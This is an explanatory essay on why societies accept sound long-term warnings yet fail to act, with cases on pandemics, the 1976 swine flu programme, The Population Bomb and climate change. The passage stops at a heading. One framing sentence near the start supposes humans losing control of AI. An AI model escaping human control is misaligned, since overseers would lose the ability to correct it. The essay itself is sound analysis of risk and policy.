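# Accurate long-term warnings that societies accepted and still failed to act on

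## What it means to accept a warning and not act

Governments and publics sometimes accept a sound forecast of serious harm years in advance and still do far too little. In July 2018, less than two years before COVID-19 arrived, the British government correctly described the threat and likely cost of a major disease outbreak in its Biological Security Strategy. But it did not make clear whose job it was to give the warning, as the security analyst Suzanne Raine recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *Wise warnings matter even more in this age of pandemics*. Other warnings do lead to action. Before January 1, 2000, programmers repaired computer systems that stored years as two digits, and those systems kept working when the date changed.

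AI systems may one day honestly warn people that humans are losing control of AI. The history of earlier warnings is one of the few guides to whether anyone would act, but it is hard to interpret because the people who study failed warnings disagree about what counts as a warning.

### Warnings, forecasts and alarms

A warning is a forecast of harm addressed to people who could prevent or reduce it. An epidemiologist who estimates the odds of a new influenza strain in a journal has made a forecast. Sending that estimate to a health minister and asking for a vaccine stockpile would make it a warning. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed decades of writing on the subject for the US National Intelligence University and found little agreement on a definition, even among intelligence professionals. The common ground was that a warning is explicit, leaves decision-makers enough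 time to decide and act, and aims to persuade them. Scholars of conflict prevention have often used the word more loosely. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that these scholars should separate signs and indications of trouble from actual warnings.

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) distinguishes claims about knowledge (what is likely to happen), relevance (why the listener should care) and action (what the listener should do). Warners combine these in different proportions. If nobody said what the response should be, it is hard to show later how far the response fell short.

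An alarm, by contrast, is about harm already under way. Raine's example is the World Health Organization (WHO), which did not call the coronavirus outbreak a pandemic until March 11, 2020, after cases outside China had risen thirteenfold in two weeks. Raine thinks it could have issued a pandemic warning at least a month earlier. This is a little harsh, because the WHO had declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert, on January 30. That declaration was an alarm for countries with many infections but still a warning for countries with none, which had some weeks left to act.

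### Six steps from warning to action

A warning is accepted when those with the power to act endorse it, whether or not they make it a priority. Acceptance in this sense is an early step between warning and action, and each step leaves a different kind of evidence.

1. Heard. The warning reached people who could act on it. Testimony, briefing papers and press reports show this, provided they date from before the harm.
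2. Officially endorsed. A government, regulator or international body stated in its own name that the warning was sound, for instance in an official report or a national risk register.
3. Publicly believed. Most people think the danger is real. The evidence is polling, preferably with the same question over many years.
4. Given priority. The issue wins money, time or votes in competition with other issues. A budget line is better evidence than a speech, and a poll that asks people to rank their concerns is better than one that asks whether they are concerned.
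5. Decided on. A law, treaty, regulation or funded programme commits somebody to particular measures.
6. Carried out and sustained. Measured results show that the measures happened and lasted. A law that nobody enforces fails here, and so does a stockpile that expires.

Societies do not always take the steps in order. A ministry can fix a technical problem before most voters have heard of it. Different institutions can also be on different steps at the same time. Max Bazerman, a Harvard scholar of decision-making, writes in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) that President Clinton and Vice President Gore may well have recognised climate change and made it a priority, but that Congress had done neither, which doomed American support for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Saying that "the United States" accepted the warning would hide this difference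 between the White House and Congress.

People often believe in a danger without making it a priority or preparing for it. *Do first responders and populations perceive risks similarly?*, a comparison of seven countries, summarises the usual reasons. Some people accept the risk in return for a benefit, such as living beside a river, while others leave the matter to someone else or lack the means to act. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, observes that many outside experts who give warnings are themselves content for officials to hear and understand them, and do not press for acceptance, priority or action.

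### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Governments rarely do literally nothing about a warning they have accepted. They commission a study or convene a panel. A study may be the right first step, but it reduces no harm by itself, and if nothing follows it, the outcome is still no action. Partial action means measures that reduce the harm but fall well short of what the warning called for. Measuring action against the warning is imperfect because warners can ask for too much. Some warnings are false alarms, and even a sound one justifies only measures that pass the cost-loss rule, which is to act when the probability of harm times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of acting.

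Action is late if it comes after a warning's lead time, the interval between the moment the warning becomes credible and the last moment at which acting would still prevent most of the harm. Late measures can be large, expensive and well designed, and they may help against the next disaster. The United States created its homeland security office, and gave it a cabinet post, only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Counting measures without considering their timing would make this look like a strong response to the earlier warnings about terrorism.

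The remaining outcome is action that prevents the harm so successfully that the warning later looks mistaken. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who described this outcome in KUNC's *The Devil Never Sleeps makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), calls it the preparedness paradox. The Y2K repairs worked, and people now often recall them as an overreaction. Slate reported that many people even concluded that Y2K had been a ruse. Vaccination programmes have the same problem, because a disease that has nearly vanished no longer frightens people. In *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of a 2013 polio campaign in Israel, a public health physician told the researchers that success in eradication amounts to "shooting yourself in the leg".

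A quiet January 1 is what one would expect whether engineers had removed a real danger or there had been none to remove, so it is not evidence for either explanation. It therefore does not by itself support Kayyem's inference that the work succeeded because nothing happened. Finding out which explanation is right requires looking at systems that nobody repaired, countries that did less, or direct measurements of the hazard. Few voters look for such evidence, so leaders can expect little reward, as Bazerman notes, for preventing disasters that the public never knew were possible.

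The "paradox of preparedness" and the "prevention paradox" are different ideas. *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, by Day and Dennis, uses the first phrase for the tendency of organisations to do nothing about a credible threat when its timing is uncertain. Epidemiologists use the second when most cases of a disease come from the many people at low risk and only a few from the small group at high risk.

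### Disbelief and surprise

Disasters can also happen because nobody foresaw them, or because nobody believed the people who did. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Paul Stares described the distinction specialists usually draw between failures of intelligence, in which nobody clearly warned senior decision-makers, and failures of policy response. A disaster nobody foresaw is a failure of intelligence. Cassandra, the princess of Greek myth who saw the future correctly and convinced no one, represents the second case, in which people hear a warning but don't believe it. When a warning is accepted but not heeded, officials at least endorse it, and the response stalls at some later stage.

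Disbelief and neglect are harder to tell apart in practice, because officials have reasons to misreport what they believe. Bazerman thought that when the administration of George W. Bush implied doubt about climate change, it was offering a political excuse for not making the issue a priority. If so, what looked like disbelief was really neglect. Bazerman presented this as a personal belief and produced no internal documents to support it. The opposite error, mistaking disbelief for acceptance, is probably more common, because a minister can easily sign a declaration endorsing a warning without being persuaded by it.

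### Why warnings fail

The standard statement of the problem in conflict prevention is *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), by Alexander George and Jane Holl. They started from the widely shared view that preventive action has no chance without early warning of a developing crisis. They then used opportunities that diplomats had missed to study the gap between having a warning and responding to it. In much of the later work, the gap is explained by a lack of political will.

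Bazerman and Michael Watkins offered a more detailed account in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. A predictable surprise is an event that catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Their leading example is September 11. The US government knew that terrorists had hijacked an Air France plane in 1994 and tried to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, that others had plotted in 1995 to hijack eleven American airliners, and that screening at American airports was lax. Bazerman and Watkins attribute the inaction to three kinds of barrier: cognitive (people discount the future and resist small, certain losses), organisational (no one person has the job of preventing the disaster) and political (a concentrated industry lobbies harder than a diffuse public). They also divide prevention into three tasks: recognising the threat,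 giving it priority and mobilising resources. Bazerman judged that the United States was failing to give climate change priority.

The obvious objection is hindsight, since after a disaster anyone can pick out the reports that pointed towards it and ignore the many that pointed elsewhere. Bazerman concedes that no one knew, and arguably no one could have known, that terrorists would use four planes to attack New York and Washington. He claims only that the weakness in airline security was known and urgent. This claim is easier to defend but less specific, because almost any disaster falls into some general class that somebody had described beforehand.

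In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R.P. Eddy focus on experts who correctly foresaw events such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but whom officials ignored or took too lightly. They draw 24 factors from these cases, which they call the Cassandra coefficient, to help analysts judge which current warnings deserve attention. The factors include a disaster that has never happened before, responsibility spread over many people, and an expert with an off-putting personality. In a talk that MIT News reported in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke added that the remedy, such as a tax, may be ideologically repugnant to the person who has to adopt it. In Clarke's view, a serious warner is a recognised expert who works from data and invites colleagues to look for mistakes.

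The method is weak because all these experts turned out to be right. Many difficult people make unprecedented predictions, and these cases cannot show how often the same factors surround an expert who is wrong. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review of the book, complains that Clarke and Eddy give officials no way to rank the new threats against the military ones that already occupy them. Garber also raises the possibility, which Clarke and Eddy passed over, that societies will come to rely on "Cassandra machines" for credible and timely warnings.

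Christoph Meyer questioned whether good warnings are as plentiful, and as simply disregarded by officials, as these accounts assume, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto studied warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Their research, published as *Warning about War*, covers three governments (the US, Britain and Germany) and three international organisations (the UN, the EU and the OSCE, Europe's main security forum). The opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treats a warning as an attempt to win attention, change attitudes and mobilise people, any of which can fail separately.

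The main finding of the concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, is that earlier researchers had counted too many warnings. Most of the analysis that reached governments was not written as a warning, or contained one that was heavily hedged or buried in routine reporting. Whether a real warning persuaded anyone depended on how hard the case was to diagnose, how much was politically at stake, how credible the warners inside government were, whether a few capable outsiders took up the cause, what else was on the agenda, and what policy officials already favoured. Meyer recalls that one of the most successful warnings the team found described the humanitarian suffering and then explained how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters at home.

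This is the most careful evidence in the field, and it corrects the habit of blaming every failure on politicians who don't listen. It applies only partly to slow harms. Foreign wars can develop in months, and the warnings about them may be few and vague, whereas scientists and officials have warned openly of some slow dangers for decades. Clear warnings of war can also fail. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies publicly and correctly described the likely attack and its timing, yet The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* judges that the policy response did not match the warning. Failed persuasion seems to be the best explanation for why warnings stall at the early steps. For warnings that officials have already endorsed, the barriers that Bazerman and Watkins describe look like the better place to start.

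In the table below, the entries for the financial crisis and pandemics describe the years before the 2008 crash and before COVID-19. Those for climate change and antibiotic resistance run to 2026.

| Case | Heard | Officially endorsed | Publicly believed | Given priority | Decided on | Carried out and sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
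| 2008 financial crisis | Yes | Partly | No | No | Very little | No |
| Antibiotic resistance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Partly |
| Pandemic preparedness | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only after outbreaks | Yes, as plans | Not sustained |
| Ozone depletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y2K | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a one-off repair |

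## Accuracy, false alarms and when acting is worth the cost

Failing to act on a warning is a mistake only if the warning was accurate enough, and the remedy cheap enough, to justify acting at the time. A long-term forecast gives the direction, size and date of a change, and sometimes its probability, and it can be right about some of these and wrong about others. In 1973 two doctors forecast that a swine-like influenza virus would emerge in people between about 1985 and 1991, as Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) recount in *The Swine Flu Affair*. They were right about the kind of virus, but the swine-origin influenza pandemic came in 2009, about 18 years after the end of that period.

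The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm even if a tornado touches down outside the warned area or period (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019). About three in four of its tornado warnings are false alarms by this standard.

The stated probability is the hardest part of a warning to check. If a forecaster gives a harm a 10% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been accurate. The only test is to collect many of the forecaster's predictions and see whether events rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. There are rarely enough forecasts of slow harms to do this, so people usually have to judge the forecaster's reasoning, and perhaps their record on shorter-range questions.

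### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) describes a study of air-raid alerts, which estimated that the public's response prevented as many as 45% of casualties in the first months of the war. At that upper figure, a correct forecast of casualties with no public response would have been nearly twice the actual number.

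The fair way to test a warning is to rerun the forecaster's method with what people actually did and compare the result with what happened. Researchers check old climate models this way, using the emissions that followed. The test works only if the warner stated in advance the conditions the warning depended on. Otherwise, the warner can always claim afterwards that people's response averted the harm.

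### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the harm arrives, the harm would cost L, and its probability is p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. If the precaution prevents a fraction e of the harm, the expected cost of taking it is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p > C / (eL)

Take prevention that costs $1 billion a year, against a harm that would cost $200 billion. If prevention halves the harm, it avoids $100 billion, so acting pays once the yearly probability exceeds 1%. A weaker measure that prevented only a tenth of the harm would avoid $20 billion, and the threshold would rise to 5%. (The example assumes that each year's spending protects only that year. Where the benefit comes decades later, the discount rate matters too.)

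A government that acts at a low threshold will pay for prevention in many years when no harm threatens. If the yearly risk is 1%, it has about a 74% chance of going thirty years without the harm ever threatening. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate a threshold for Aesop's shepherd boy. They value an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and the sheep that a wolf would kill at $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three.

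The rule minimises the average loss, which suits a government that faces many separate risks and can absorb any one of them. It sets the threshold too high when a single loss could be ruinous. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives the example of a harm that occurs on one occasion in thirty and costs ten times as much as the precaution. To minimise the average loss, a forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8% of the occasions when the harm doesn't occur, compared with about 23% to limit the worst total losses.

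### When waiting is rational

Even when the expected benefit of acting exceeds its cost, waiting may be better. Suppose a one-off programme costs $10 billion and would avoid $100 billion of losses from a harm with a 20% probability. Acting now has an expected gain of $10 billion. Suppose also that a year of research would settle whether the harm is coming, but that starting a year late would cut the avoidable loss to $80 billion. The government would then spend the money only if the harm was coming, so waiting would have an expected gain of 20% of $70 billion, or $14 billion, which is more than the gain from acting now. If the delay cut the avoidable loss to $50 billion, the expected gain from waiting would fall to $8 billion and the government should act at once.

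"We need more research" can be a good reason to delay, provided that someone is doing the research and will have the answer before the lead time runs out. A government can often split the decision, doing the urgent part now and leaving the rest until it knows more.

### The ignored warnings that nobody remembers

The most serious objection to learning from famous failures is that people forget the ignored warnings that did not come true. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings about different harms, each with a true probability of 10%, and acting makes sense only above 20%. They would be right to ignore them all. About ten of the harms would still happen, and a historian who started from those disasters would find ten accurate warnings and ten apparent cases of negligence, but would not see the other 90 warnings. Clarke and Eddy chose their Cassandras in much this way.

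Hindsight bias can make a reasonable precaution look foolish when no disaster follows. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. People he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

### Swine flu in 1976

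Early in 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza virus similar to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. By March 10, when a federal advisory committee met, nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Neustadt and Fineberg learned from later interviews that most of the others privately put the chance at 2 to 20%, but the group did not debate these numbers at the meeting. The committee recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Ford agreed.

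The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks on a budget of $137 million (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). David Sencer had been director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which ran it. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the vaccinations in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases. Later research found a much smaller risk or no proven link.

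In January 1977 The Harvard Crimson's *Flu Flop* said that the chances of an epidemic had been "always extremely small" and that the facts had been available ten months earlier. The advisers' private estimates contradict this. At a 2% chance, spending $137 million made sense if it would prevent about $6.9 billion of losses in an epidemic, or roughly 0.4% of that year's American GDP. At 20%, preventing $0.7 billion would have been enough. A severe pandemic could easily have cost more than either figure, so the warning justified an expensive response. But this calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which are a reason not to vaccinate people before it is necessary.

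*The Swine Flu Affair* makes a better criticism than the Crimson's. In the concluding chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer treated ordering the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Only the order was urgent, because manufacturers had just finished that year's production and were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs they grew the vaccine in. One committee member, Russell Alexander, had favoured stockpiling the vaccine until there was more evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg would have set a trigger for mass vaccination that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

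Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of the virus reappearing, but it was easy to be confident once the danger had passed. Storing the vaccine still looks like the better choice, because months of intense surveillance had found no further spread by the autumn, and each month without spread made waiting less risky.

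### *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in that decade. World population kept growing, as Ehrlich expected, but his forecast of deaths was roughly a hundred times too high.

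The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice grown with fertiliser and irrigation, began too early to have been the world's response to the warning, so a defender can't cite it as evidence that the warning worked. The Rockefeller Foundation began its crop programme in Mexico in 1943, the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up a rice research institute in the Philippines in 1960, and India was importing Mexican wheat seed in bulk by 1966.

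The general fear of famine, which predated Ehrlich's forecast, probably did help to prevent famine. Rockefeller officials were worrying about population and food by the early 1950s, and Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who led the wheat work, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that it had won only a breathing space while population growth continued. This does not excuse Ehrlich's own forecast, because he had ruled out the success of any such programme. He also presented mass starvation as a certainty, so a single failure counts heavily against him. It counts less against the swine flu advisers, whose own odds made a winter without swine flu the most likely result.

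Ignoring part of Ehrlich's advice was plainly right. He endorsed a proposal to end food aid to countries that were supposedly beyond saving, including India. Within a few years India was growing far more of its own grain.

### Whether false alarms blunt later warnings

In 1976 CDC staff worried that people would accuse them of crying wolf if no pandemic came. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, forecasters should warn less often than the cost-loss rule implies. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which forecasters start to warn. The best threshold for a very cheap precaution then rises from near zero to 58%. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

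Most of the evidence comes from tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. But they inferred people's behaviour from the casualties. Black and Ashley note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that Simmons and Sutter had no direct evidence that false alarms made warnings less credible.

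In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after a recent warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution. Yet nearly two thirds of respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, when in most areas they made up more than half of all warnings. The actual rate did not predict what people believed it to be. False alarms that people have not noticed seem unlikely to put them off, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, and most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no effect.

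Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and also found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Japan, instead found that people who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Again, their beliefs were unrelated to the actual rate.

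Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, randomly assigned British participants to accurate or error-prone forecasts and let them pay for protection over ten rounds. Participants whose forecasts had produced many false alarms paid less after a warning, but the probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect. False alarms probably weaken people's response to later warnings a little, and stating a probability each time seems a sensible way to limit this.

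None of this fully applies to slow harms, because one agency may warn the same county about tornadoes every year, while warnings of slow harms come from different experts on different subjects, often decades apart. False alarms may do more to discourage the people who give warnings than the people who hear them. A new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

### What a fair sample would contain

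Swine flu and *The Population Bomb* are famous false alarms because one led to a costly public programme and the other was a bestseller. People forget the warnings that a committee filed away and that never came true. To include them, a researcher would have to start from warnings rather than disasters, and choose them before anyone knew the outcome. One could follow every hazard in a national risk register from a given year for decades. A government has already endorsed those warnings, so the sample would suit a study of accepted warnings.

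For each warning, the researcher would record the direction, size, date and probability that the warner gave, any conditions attached, and the cost and likely effect of the proposed remedy. The sample would have to include warnings that officials heeded and ones they ignored, and the researcher would judge each against what people actually did. A researcher who studies only the well-known failures can learn where and why a response stalled, but not what share of sound warnings go unheeded.

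## Climate change: official acceptance and partial action

In 1992 more than 150 governments signed a treaty on global warming caused by greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal, oil and gas. Scientists had been warning them for more than a decade, and by signing, the governments clearly endorsed those warnings. Yet annual CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are now about two thirds higher than in 1990.

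### From a scientific estimate to a treaty

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust predictions that rising CO2 would warm the climate. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa et al., 1979), they estimated that doubling CO2 would most probably warm the climate by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, with no clear sign of it until a large change was already inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

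Charney's group was not asked to recommend policy and did not do so. Congress ordered a fuller study, but the American government had still not endorsed the warning in 1983, when a second academy panel advised more research rather than a move away from fossil fuels.

In October 1985, two UN agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions invited climate scientists to Villach, Austria, to review the evidence. The scientists concluded that CO2, methane and other greenhouse gases could together have the same warming effect as a doubling of CO2 before the middle of the 21st century. They added that governments' energy policies could profoundly affect how much warming followed, and asked policymakers to start working with them on the options. The council's successor, the International Science Council, describes the meeting as the spark that led to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate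 Change (IPCC).

The climate scientist Tom Wigley took a different view of the Villach meeting, calling it a "waffly non-event", according to All Our Yesterdays' *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025). *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz, 1997) offers a way to reconcile the two views. The science at Villach was much the same as before, but the scientists drew more urgent policy conclusions from it, partly because they now thought governments might act on a global environmental problem.

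Politicians began to pay attention in the hot American summer of 1988. On June 23 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) attributed the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and the Portland Press Herald reported that he saw only a 1% chance of being wrong. Within weeks several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate CO2, according to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*, but none became law.

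Four days after Hansen's testimony, more than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries met in Toronto. The World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) called for cutting CO2 emissions to about 20% below 1988 levels by 2005 as an "initial global goal". It estimated that stabilizing atmospheric CO2 would require cuts of more than 50%. The participants could not bind their governments to either figure.

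In November 1989, ministers from more than 70 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands and declared that human activity was seriously altering the atmosphere at an unprecedented rate. The White House (1989) announced that the United States had agreed with other industrialised nations to stabilise CO2 emissions "as soon as possible", but gave no date. It also planned to double spending on climate research to about $1 billion. Even prompt stabilisation would have fallen far short of what the Toronto conference had called for. CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, so steady emissions at that level would have kept raising its concentration and warming the planet.

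The UN's weather and environment agencies, WMO and UNEP, set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. The IPCC's scientists were certain that human emissions were adding to the greenhouse effect. They expected uncontrolled emissions to warm the planet by about 0.3°C per decade, reaching about 4°C above pre-industrial levels before 2100. The assessment was not binding. Later that year, scientists at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva agreed that the remaining uncertainties "must not be the basis for deferring societal responses".

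The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. Its only target was much weaker. Industrialised countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the wording was too loose to enforce. American emissions rose over the decade, and the group as a whole emitted less in 2000 than in 1990 mainly because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed.

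The proposed emissions target weakened at each stage as the warning passed from scientists to governments. It began as a 20% cut by 2005, became a freeze with no date, and ended as an aim that applied only to rich countries. Governments could also withdraw their endorsement, as the Trump administration did in January 2026 when it announced that the United States would leave the convention.

### How accurate the early projections were

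Climate projections depend on how much fossil fuel people burn. Charney's group expected CO2 to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, and 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2%. Emissions have grown by about 1.4% a year since 1979, and the CO2 concentration is now 54% above its pre-industrial level. It will not reach twice the pre-industrial level by 2030, which is consistent with the group's projection of a later doubling under slower growth.

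Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, made the most systematic check. They collected 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, drawn from the first three IPCC assessments and from papers published before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and CO2. They included every projection that met these criteria, whether or not it proved accurate.

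They first compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2017. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

They then corrected for wrong guesses about what people would emit. The correction uses forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollutants, so it covers more than CO2. For each projection, and for the real world, they divided the change in temperature (ΔT) by the change in forcing (ΔF) and scaled the result to a doubling of CO2, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

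Warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The scenario Hansen considered the most plausible in 1988 overestimated later warming by about 54%, which critics have often cited. But it also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, the group of gases that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) later restricted to protect the ozone layer. Correcting for the difference in forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) reduces the overestimate of warming to about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

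The rise from 10 to 14 slightly overstates the benefit of the correction. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its error included zero, and uncertainty about past forcing widens that interval. The average skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, was 0.69 with or without the correction. Several models from the 1970s were also accurate partly by luck. They ignored the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made their projections too warm, and ignored gases other than CO2, which made their projections too cool.

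Hausfather and colleagues found that past climate models did not systematically predict too much or too little warming. The earliest modelers were predicting warming when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades. The warning about temperature was accurate enough to act on. Hausfather and colleagues did not test forecasts of the damage from warming, which were much less certain.

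### What has happened to emissions, warming and costs

In 1990 the world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels and cement. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025, although the range of estimates includes a small rise. Much of the projected fall comes from the Iran conflict, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. Deforestation and other land-use changes bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, a record.

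However, growth in total CO2 emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year over the past decade. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, as Zeke Hausfather and Pierre Friedlingstein explain in Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

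These technologies spread because they became cheap. Between 2010 and 2024 the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90%, and from new onshore wind farms by about 70%. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by roughly 90%.

In its October 2026 Emissions Gap Report, UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Both figures exceed what governments promised in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which was to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C, at least for a time. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then declines.

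### Whether this counts as failure

People who call the response a failure can point to emissions data. The Toronto conference wanted emissions to be a fifth below their 1988 level by 2005, but that year they were about a third above it. More than half of all the CO2 ever released from fossil fuels has been emitted since 1990, after governments had endorsed the warning. Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, notes that emissions are above even the "High" scenario in the newest set that climate modellers use.

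Delay has also made the remaining task harder. Toronto's goal required emissions to fall by about 1.3% a year for 17 years. UNEP's most ambitious scenario requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or almost 6% a year. Countries have pledged cuts of only 11 to 15% for 2035, according to the text of the UNEP report in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Toronto's goal was only a first step, so it is not equivalent to UNEP's scenario, but comparing them gives an idea of how much an early start would have helped.

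Climate action looks like a partial success when compared with what might have happened without it. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 4°C of warming by the end of this century if nobody controlled emissions, and current policies put the world on course for 2.8°C. Because damage probably rises faster than temperature, avoiding the fourth degree may matter more than avoiding the second. UNEP also finds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than expected, and that climate policies have had real effects on emissions.

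Only part of that improvement is a response to the warning. Hausfather and colleagues found that forcing grew 55% faster in the IPCC's 1990 projection than it actually did through 2017. Some of the difference was unrelated to climate policy. The Soviet collapse cut emissions, and governments restricted CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, to protect the ozone layer. Climate policy contributed more in the last ten or fifteen years. German solar subsidies, which began on a large scale in 2000, created a market that Chinese manufacturers expanded, and larger production lowered the price for everyone.

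"Partial action" seems the right description of the response. Each level of warming has its own lead time. The response came too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, but there is still time to avoid 3°C. The projected 2.8°C could rise again if governments weaken the policies it assumes.

### Why the response was slow

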